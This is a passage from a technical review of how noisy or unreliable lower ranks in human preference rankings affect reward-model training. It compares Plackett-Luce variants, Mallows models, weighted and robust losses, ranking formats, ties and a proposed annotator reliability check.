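The four-phase model fits best and has fewer parameters than either rival. Under this model, an estimated 98% of people began in the careful phase, but about half had left it by the sixth pick. People can move only one phase at a time, so everyone who left first entered the noisier phase, whose scale of 0.44 is well above pure guessing. About 13% of people in the guessing phase returned to careful ranking after each pick, which would make their middle ranks less reliable than their bottom ones. The average stage scales show little sign of this pattern, because they decline almost steadily.

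With lists of four or five responses, a single ranking has too few picks to reveal such phases, so fitting the model would require many rankings from each annotator. Castelein and colleagues warn that the fit to the political data risks overfitting, because each person gave only one ranking and the model had to estimate how 15 tastes varied together.

They also applied the model to changes over a whole session, using 18 choices between pairs of meals. In the group told how healthy each meal was, about 17% of people began by choosing at random and took five choices on average to stop. By the end, only about 5% were choosing at random because of fatigue. Annotators' first few lists may therefore be as suspect as their last few, and noise in those early lists would affect every rank position.

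### Horse races and the Mallows model

Gamblers who bet on the first three finishers need something better than Plackett-Luce, which overstates a favourite's chance of coming second when it fails to win. *Searching for Positive Returns at the Track* had used finishing orders to get more precise estimates from 200 races. In 1994 Bill Benter, a professional gambler in Hong Kong, described a correction that damps the lower places. If horse $j$ has winning probability $\pi_j$, its chance of coming second, once the winner is known, is

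$$\frac{\pi_j^{\gamma}}{\sum_{l}\pi_l^{\gamma}},$$

where the sum covers the horses that remain. The formula for third place uses another exponent, $\delta$. Benter's estimates were about 0.81 for $\gamma$ and 0.65 for $\delta$.

Under Plackett-Luce, $\pi_j$ is proportional to $e^{r_j}$, so $\pi_j^{\gamma}$ is proportional to $e^{\gamma r_j}$. Benter's exponents are therefore stage scales. *The Application of Ranking Probability Models to Racetrack Betting* describes a simple formula of the same kind by Lo and Bacon-Shone. It closely approximates the models with normal and gamma running times and fits real races equally well. So stage scales can correct for the wrong noise distribution with little added complexity. But a low scale doesn't prove that a ranker was careless, since no judge ranks the horses in these races.

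Benter's formula takes the winning probabilities as given, which suggests a simple diagnostic for reward models. A developer could train the network on top choices alone, freeze it, and then fit the scales for the later picks. Noise in the later picks couldn't bias the rewards, but those picks wouldn't make the rewards more precise either.

The generalised Mallows model, which Fligner and Verducci introduced in 1986, does without rewards altogether. It assumes a central order of the items and counts, at each stage, how many better items the ranker passed over. If that number is $V_k$, the probability of a ranking is

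$$P=\prod_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{\phi_k^{V_k}}{1+\phi_k+\dots+\phi_k^{K-k}} .$$

As with Mallows-RMJ, each better item the ranker passes over multiplies the chance of the pick by a constant, here $\phi_k$, which lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the ranker never passes over a better item, and at 1 the pick is random. The ordinary Mallows model uses the same $\phi$ for every pick.

For rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with a second-stage scale of 0.5, the fitted constants would be about 0.37 at the first stage and 0.54 at the second. With equal scales they would be 0.37 and 0.30, so the second constant reflects the extra noise. But the model doesn't account for the size of the gaps between rewards. With rewards of 5, 0.2 and 0 and a ranker who is equally reliable at both stages, the constants would be 0.02 and 0.80. An analyst would infer that the ranker chose almost at random after the first pick, when the last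 two responses were in fact almost equal.

This makes the model a poor way to separate carelessness from crowding. It is also awkward for training a reward model, because the central order for a new prompt has to come from sorting the network's scores, and sorting has to be approximated to give the smooth gradients that training needs.

### Giving the lower ranks less weight

A simpler change is to leave the probabilities alone and multiply each stage's loss by a weight. Researchers who train search engines call the full Plackett-Luce loss ListMLE. The position-aware version is

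$$L=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}w_k\ln\frac{e^{r_{i_k}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{r_{i_j}}},$$

with weights $w_k$ that fall from the top of the ranking to the bottom. One choice is $w_k=2^{K-k}-1$, which gives the four picks in a list of five weights of 15, 7, 3 and 1.

These weights reduce the bias from noisy lower picks but don't remove it. Suppose five responses have nearly equal rewards and every pick after the first has a scale of 0.5. The ordinary loss shrinks the rewards to 0.65 of their true size, and the weighted loss shrinks them to 0.80. If all the picks were equally reliable, the weighted loss would need about 1.6 times as many rankings as the ordinary loss for the same precision, and a loss that uses only the top choice would need about 3.4 times as many.

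Changing a stage's weight has a different effect from changing its scale. In the three-response example with a second-stage scale of 0.5, halving the second stage's weight raises the fitted multiplier only from 0.79 to 0.87, while putting the correct scale in the formula raises it to 1.

The same applies to rankings that a developer splits into pairs. The loss can include both a weight and a scale:

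$$L=-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\sum_{j=k+1}^{K}w_k\ln\sigma\big(\lambda_k(r_{i_k}-r_{i_j})\big).$$

If the noise is Gumbel at each stage, the right $\lambda_k$ gives every pair the correct odds, and the weights $w_k$ affect only precision. With every $\lambda_k$ fixed at 1, the weights can reduce the error from ignoring rank-dependent noise but can't eliminate it. They can also add error, since Zhao and Xia proved that unequal weights on rank positions bias pairwise estimates under normal noise.

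Search researchers usually give the top ranks more weight because users look there first, not because the labels lower down are less accurate. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) gives documents with rating $t$ a weight of $2^t-1$ and compares each document only with those rated lower. If four documents have ratings 3, 3, 2 and 1, the loss doesn't compare the first two with each other.

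That second feature may be more useful for preference data than the weights, because it would let annotators tie responses they can't rank against each other, without forcing a guess or discarding what they know about the other responses. The resulting models did notably better than earlier ones on four public search datasets, but the new models combined several changes, so the results don't show how much the weights contributed.

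### Training against the worst possible ranking

Another approach assumes that any ranking might be wrong and trains the model to do reasonably well even then. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, use the loss

$$\ell_{\text{robust}}=(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{observed ranking})+\rho\,\max_{\text{all rankings}}\ell ,$$

where $\ell$ is the Plackett-Luce loss and $\rho$ is the share of probability that an imagined opponent can move to another ranking. With $\rho=0.05$, the observed ranking keeps 95% of the weight and the least probable ranking gets 5%.

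Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking, the one with the highest loss, always puts the responses in ascending order of their current rewards, which avoids a slow search through every ranking. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the observed order A, B, C has a loss of 0.72 and the worst order C, B, A has a loss of 3.72, so the robust loss is 0.87. The extra term penalizes large gaps between rewards, which makes the model less confident.

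The method was tested on UltraFeedback, with four responses to each prompt and two kinds of artificial error. One swapped the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores. The other moved a lower-ranked response to first place. For Qwen3-8B, the table shows Kendall's tau between the trained model's rankings and uncorrupted held-out rankings.

| Training rankings | Pairwise DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
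|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrupted | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest pair swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| False winner in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| False winner in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

The robust loss helped most when every ranking had a false winner, but it recovered only about a sixth of the lost agreement. Its other gains were under 0.01, and it did slightly worse on clean data. Doubling $\rho$ to 0.10 made it worse than ordinary Plackett-Luce in every row. The smaller Qwen3-0.6B showed a similar gain when every ranking had a false winner, from 0.119 to 0.154.

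Wu and colleagues also had the language model generate its own responses during training, and a fixed reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the trained 8-billion-parameter model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. With four responses per prompt, GPT-4 favoured the model trained without the robust term 23.8% of the time and the one trained with $\rho=0.05$ 28.9% of the time. With two responses, the figures were 25.0% and 27.7%. The robust term may therefore matter more for longer lists, although with four responses a $\rho$ of 0.02 gave only 24.2%.

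None of these tests made the lower picks noisier. False winners are nearly the opposite problem, and the closest pair can be anywhere in the list. When late picks are noisy, the robust loss could worsen the shrinkage. In the three-response example with a second-stage scale of 0.5, ordinary Plackett-Luce shrinks the common multiplier to 0.79, and adding the robust term with $\rho=0.05$ shrinks it to about 0.66. A version that let the opponent reorder only the lower ranks would not affect the first pick, but would still pull the poorer responses' scores closer together.

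### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the middle ranks look unreliable only because the responses there are close in quality, Plackett-Luce already allows for it. The middle column below therefore covers only rankers who take less care over the middle picks. For the last column, the rank-ordered probit directly addresses the problem when the noise is normal. Yan and Yoo instead propose a more flexible logit with stage scales, latent classes and tastes that vary between people, so that less of the ranking depends on the assumed noise.

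| Remedy | Noisier late picks | Less care in the middle | Wrong noise distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping lower ranks | Removes the bias but loses information | Also discards a reliable bottom | Stops the drift, but the top-choice fit still assumes Gumbel noise |
| Stage scales, including Benter's | Remove the bias if people are alike | Work if each stage has its own scale | Often a good approximation, but the scales no longer measure care |
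| Latent classes | Suit people who can rank to different depths | Fail in the basic version, which allows no recovery | Can mistake the shape of the noise for inability to rank |
| Changing phases | Work with long lists or many lists per person | Work if people can return to a careful phase | Untested on rankings |
| Generalised Mallows | Registers the noise but confuses it with close rewards | Has the same weakness | Avoids Gumbel noise but ignores the size of the gaps |
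| Lower weights for lower ranks | Reduce the bias | Also play down a reliable bottom | Can bias pairwise fits under normal noise |
| Robust listwise loss | Untested, and may shrink rewards further | Untested | Untested |

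## How should rankings be collected when some positions are unreliable?

For lists of about five responses, a sensible default is to ask annotators to rank the best two or three, let them tie the rest, and have a random sample of annotators rank the whole list. This avoids most forced guesses and keeps much of the information. The evidence is indirect, because the studies that compare formats used simulated raters or surveys about jobs and public policy, not people ranking language model outputs.

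### How much each format reveals

The table compares formats for five responses of nearly equal quality, assuming the annotator takes equal care over every pick. A format with 50% of the information needs twice as many lists to estimate the rewards as precisely as a full ranking does.

| Format | Picks | Information, Gumbel noise | Information, normal noise | Where a careless pick does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
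| Full ranking | 4 | 100% | 100% | Any rank, most likely the lower ones |
| Top three in order | 3 | 82% | 93% | The top three ranks |
| Top two in order | 2 | 57% | 79% | The top two ranks |
| Three favourites, no order | 3 | 75% | 72% | The boundary between third and fourth |
| Two favourites, no order | 2 | 56% | 72% | The boundary between second and third |
| Best and worst | 2 | 87% | 85% | Both ends |
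| Best only | 1 | 29% | 53% | First place |

Asking only for the best and worst responses seems efficient, since it gives over 80% of the information in a full ranking with half the picks. Under Gumbel noise, most of that information comes from the worst pick, because a mediocre response is more likely to finish first by luck than a good one is to finish last. A developer who assumes Gumbel noise may therefore underestimate how informative best-of-$n$ comparisons are.

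Asking for more ranks would not be worthwhile if it made people choose their favourite less carefully. Caparrós, Oviedo and Campos (2008), in *Would You Choose Your Preferred Option?*, tested for this effect in a survey about planting cork oaks in southern Spain. Some people chose one option from each set, while others, apparently a separate sample, ranked the options. Estimates from the choices and from the first ranks were statistically indistinguishable. In the supplement, *AJAE appendix for 'Would you choose your preferred option?'* (2007), how often an option came first differed significantly between the two formats for only two of the 17 options.

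Earlier studies had found differences between the ranking and choice formats, which Caparrós and colleagues attributed partly to flaws in the comparisons. List length may also matter. *Are ranking preferences information methods comparable with the choice experiment information* cites 2013 work by Akaichi and colleagues in which results from the two formats differed more as the number of options grew.

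### Does asking for the worst help?

In a repeated best-worst task, people name the best and worst options, then do the same with those that remain. This settles the ends of the list first. *Exploring scale effects of best/worst rank ordered choice data* (Scarpa, Notaro and colleagues, 2009) used this task with 107 visitors to an Alpine valley, who each ranked 16 sets of five options for managing mountain pastures. The researchers fitted the answers as ordinary top-down rankings, with a separate scale for each stage.

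With the first pick's scale set to 1, their best-fitting model gives scales of 0.72 for the second pick, 0.50 for the third and 0.92 for the fourth. The lowest scale is therefore in the middle of the ranking, which people filled last, rather than at the bottom, where studies of ordinary rankings usually find it. However, the high scale at the last pick may mainly reflect how consistently visitors rejected abandoning the pastures, an option that appeared in every set and that most of them strongly disliked. These figures come from a conference draft. The published version, Scarpa and colleagues (2011), also supports the method, but the study had no group that ranked the options in the usual way.

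*Two for the price of one* compared three formats by randomly assigning people to best-worst questions, ordinary ranking, or "best-best" questions, which ask for the favourite and then the favourite among the rest. First choices in the best-worst group were consistent, but its second choices performed worst of the three formats. People reported that ranking was the least difficult format and preferred it, while the second choices in best-best were the most statistically efficient.

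In that experiment, first and second choices reflected different preferences, beyond any difference in noise, so a separate scale for each stage could not fully account for the gap between them. *Estimation of stochastic scale with best-worst data* raises the same concern about pooling successive best-worst choices.

Yoo and Doiron (2013), in *The use of alternative preference elicitation methods in complex discrete choice experiments*, asked 526 Australian nursing students and recent graduates to name the best and worst features of single jobs, then the best and worst of three jobs. In the three-job sets, the second pick had an average stage scale of 0.58. Carelessness need not explain all of this, since Yan and Yoo's perfectly coherent rankers with normally distributed noise produced a similar scale of 0.67.

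The format also changed what people seemed to value. Most coefficients for features other than salary were about 7.1 times as large in the single-job task as in the three-job task, but the salary coefficients were only 3.5 times as large. Salary therefore counted for about twice as much, relative to the other features, when people compared whole jobs. This probably wasn't because comparing three jobs took more effort, since simply asking people whether they would accept one job produced relative weights similar to those from the three-job task. Annotators who mark the best and worst features of a response might also show different priorities from those who compare whole responses.

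### Fitting "my three favourites, in no order"

An annotator may be able to spot three good responses without being able to order them. The likelihood can do without the order, because the probability of the answer is the sum of the probabilities of every ranking that agrees with it. If $S$ is the set of $n$ favourites, then

$$P(S)=\sum_{\text{orders } i_1,\dots,i_n \text{ of } S}\ \prod_{k=1}^{n}\frac{e^{r_{i_k}}}{\sum_{j\notin\{i_1,\dots,i_{k-1}\}}e^{r_j}} .$$

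If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the answer "A and B" is consistent with two rankings, $A > B > C$ and $B > A > C$. Its probability is the sum of theirs, $0.486+0.216=0.702$.

Allison and Christakis proposed this sum for tied ranks. In *Estimating Preferences from Coarse Rankings*, Albagli (2026) proves that for sets of favourites it is equivalent to the multichoice logit, a 1999 model that few researchers have used. Analysts can therefore fit the model to such answers with Stata's command by giving all the favourites the same rank.

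The older formula is still useful for large sets. It starts at 1, subtracts the chance that an unchosen response beats each favourite, and corrects for double counting. In the example, it gives

$$1-P(C\succ A)-P(C\succ B)+P(C \text{ beats both})=1-0.119-0.269+0.090=0.702 .$$

For ten favourites, this takes about a thousand terms, while the sum over orders takes 3.6 million. For three, either is easy to compute and could serve directly as a reward model's loss.

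Dropping the order within the set protects against guesses about that order, but not against guesses about which responses belong in the set. If the annotator chooses the third favourite carelessly, the error affects the comparison of that response with every response left out. The formula also assumes that all the unordered picks are equally reliable.

### Ties and permission to stop

Summing over the possible orders of tied responses makes sense when the question forces the tie, because the annotator may well have an order in mind. If the annotator chose the tie, the responses probably seemed close, and discarding such ties, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, can exaggerate the gaps between rewards.

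Suppose B's reward is 1 higher than C's, and an annotator declares a tie whenever their noisy scores differ by less than 1. With Gumbel noise, B wins 50% of the time, C wins 12%, and they tie 38%. If the ties are discarded, B wins 81% of the remaining comparisons, which implies a reward gap of 1.43 instead of 1.

Keeping the ties corrects this. If ties count as failures, the log-odds of a win are 0 for B and −2 for C. Half the difference is 1, which is the true gap. *A Unified Framework for Choice Experiments* (2024) proposes a general model for rankings that allows ties as well as strict preferences.

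Another option is to let people stop ranking when they become unsure. *Why Not Allow Individuals to Rank Freely?* (Beaumais, Casabianca and colleagues, 2016) did this in a survey of 530 people in Corsica about waste management. Free stopping removed much of the uneven noise caused by differences in people's ability to rank. But the full rankings gave very different estimates from the shorter rankings that people considered accurate.

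Less noise could explain some of that difference, but so could selection. *Improving Solid Waste Management in the Island of Beauty (Corsica)* (2015) found strong differences between two classes of respondents in what they would pay to reduce environmental damage, and these differences were related to how well people said they could rank. If confident rankers have different priorities, the lower ranks will overrepresent those priorities.

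Suppose half the annotators would rank B above C 88% of the time, while the other half stop before comparing them and would guess if forced to choose. Letting annotators stop early yields an 88% preference for B, while requiring a full ranking yields 69%. The 88% figure is more useful if the annotators who stopped couldn't see a real difference in quality. But if they understood both responses and were indifferent, it overstates the average preference.

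A model can also use the length of each list. *Statistical Models of Top-k Partial Orders* (Awadelkarim and Ugander, 2024) describes two approaches. Composite models treat a short list as a full ranking cut off at some length. Augmented models treat stopping as one of the choices available while building the list, so they could account for people stopping more often when the remaining responses are close in quality.

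The developer can check either model by having a random sample of annotators finish every list. If their forced picks imply the same relative weights on accuracy, clarity and other features, but all the weights are smaller, extra noise is a plausible explanation. If the relative weights change, the annotators who stop early probably have different preferences, and the developer shouldn't treat the lower ranks that others chose to fill in as typical.

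### Short lists and chosen pairs

Under Plackett-Luce, a full ranking of five similar responses gives about as much information as 5.4 separate pairwise comparisons. An annotator has to read only five responses to rank them, whereas comparing five separate pairs can require reading ten.

Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, simulated raters ordering 1,000 texts by how biased their wording was. Three rounds of lists of ten, with each text appearing in three lists, gave the best balance of accuracy and effort. The resulting order correlated at 0.93 with the true order and took effort equivalent to 1,500 comparisons. Comparing pairs directly took 12,000 comparisons to reach 0.92.

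That saving assumes that ranking ten texts takes as much effort as five comparisons. If it took as much as 25, the lists would take the effort of 7,500 comparisons, still less than the pairs. The simulated noise depended on how similar the texts were, not on their rank, so the lists had no unreliable positions. The lists within a round didn't overlap, so comparing texts across lists requires some link between them, such as grouping each text with different ones in the next round.

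When people rank only a few of many options, the analyst can treat the unranked ones as tied. *Analyzing preferences ranking when there are too many alternatives* (Lam, Koning and Franses) offers a method for such data that also tests whether parts of the rankings are random.

Inferring missing pairs from people's other answers is riskier. Madansky, a market researcher, gives an example with 100 people's rankings of five products. An interviewer who asked only about 1 against 2, 2 against 3, 3 against 4, 4 against 5, and 1 against 5 could infer the order of products 2 and 5 for just 31 people. Of these, 61% prefer product 2, compared with 48% of all 100. These 31 people aren't a random sample, and people who choose to fill in optional lower ranks may not be one either.

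Another way to avoid late picks is to ask only for pairs and choose each pair using the earlier answers. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) compared several schemes using simulated raters and 100 items. The best method, Swiss InfoGain, adapts the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which matches players with similar scores. Swiss InfoGain prioritises pairs with the largest $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the estimated chance that one item wins. This value is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one item has a 90% chance of winning.

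A Bradley-Terry model fit to random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to outperform Swiss InfoGain. The paper reports that Swiss InfoGain itself used about 550 comparisons in one experiment and under 2,500 in another. Even at the higher figure, it used about 86% fewer comparisons.

Reward models offer less room for this kind of saving because five responses to a prompt have only ten possible pairs. The 100 items have 4,950, so 17,500 comparisons would cover each pair more than three times. Annotators would also have to wait for the scores to update between rounds. According to Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, an ordinary Swiss tournament sorts the best and worst items well but sorts the middle ones less clearly.

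The Swiss methods used Elo ratings, which change after each result or round, so pair selection may not explain all of the gains. In Haak and Schaer's simulations, matching items with similar scores always beat random matching, and a Bradley-Terry fit always beat Elo on the same comparisons. A developer could therefore choose pairs adaptively and fit Bradley-Terry at the end.

If only the best few responses matter, quick ratings can shorten the list of candidates. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents an algorithm that combines thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with comparisons. Ratings are most useful early, for finding the strongest candidates, and comparisons later, for ordering them. The method beat the existing benchmarks in simulation, but it leaves poor responses largely unordered, and a reward model may need to learn from those too.

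### A small reliability check

Before paying for a large dataset, a developer can test which ranks are reliable for the actual annotators and prompts. For lists of five, the check could work as follows:

1. Draw about 350 prompts at random from the pool intended for training, spread them over many annotators, and collect full rankings.
2. After two weeks or so, have the same annotators rank the same responses again in a fresh display order. A language-model ranker needs only the reshuffle.
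3. For each pair of neighbouring ranks in the first ranking, calculate how often the second ranking keeps the two responses in the same order.
4. For any pair of ranks that looks weak, show the two responses on their own to the same annotators after another delay, and calculate how often they keep the original order.

Random reranking would give 50% agreement for every neighbouring pair, so this measure doesn't favour the ends of the list. The second session should also present each list at a similar point in the annotator's working day. In the best-fitting model by Scarpa and colleagues, reliability more than doubled between a visitor's first set and the eleventh, then fell to about 1.3 times its starting level by the sixteenth.

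The number of repeats comes from the usual formula for comparing two proportions. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 60% agreement at the 5% significance level, it gives

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.7\times0.3+0.6\times0.4)}{(0.7-0.6)^2}\approx 353 .$$

Each list that is ranked twice provides one result for every neighbouring pair of ranks, so about 353 such lists are enough to compare two pairs. Comparing the top pair with all three lower pairs, with a correction for multiple tests, takes about 470 lists. Distinguishing 70% from 65% would take about 1,370. These figures assume independent results, so they are approximate when several lists come from one annotator.

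Suppose the check produced these results:

| Neighbouring ranks | Same order when reranking the whole list | Same order when seeing only the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 72% | 73% |
| 2 and 3 | 70% | 71% |
| 3 and 4 | 69% | 70% |
| 4 and 5 | 60% | 70% |

Annotators can order the bottom two responses fairly well when they see only those two, but less well at the end of a list. The developer could keep lists of five, ask for the top three in order and leave the last two tied. This rank depth of three retains 82% of the information in a careful full ranking under Gumbel noise and 93% under normal noise.

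If annotators also agreed 60% of the time on the bottom pair when they saw it alone, the disagreement would probably be due to the two responses being close in quality. Plackett-Luce already allows for this, so the developer could keep the full ranking. If, from the second and third ranks onwards, annotators agreed much less within the list than on the same pairs shown alone, shorter lists would be better.

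How much shorter depends on the stage scales, which the developer can estimate from the same rankings. The next table shows the information gained per response read, relative to separate pairs. It assumes responses of similar quality, one scale for every pick after the first, and a fit that uses the correct scales.

| Responses in the list | Later picks as reliable as the first | Later scale of 0.65 | Later scale of 0.5 |
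|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 1.92 | 1.24 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 2.17 | 1.29 | 1.02 |
| 9 | 2.74 | 1.39 | 0.98 |

If every pick is equally careful, ranking a list of nine gives nearly three times as much information per response read as comparing separate pairs. When later picks are twice as noisy as the first, that advantage disappears, and lists of three or four do slightly better than longer ones. Counting the time spent reading the prompt would still favour longer lists somewhat. The noise scales may also improve with a shorter list, so it's worth repeating the check at the new length before collecting the full dataset.
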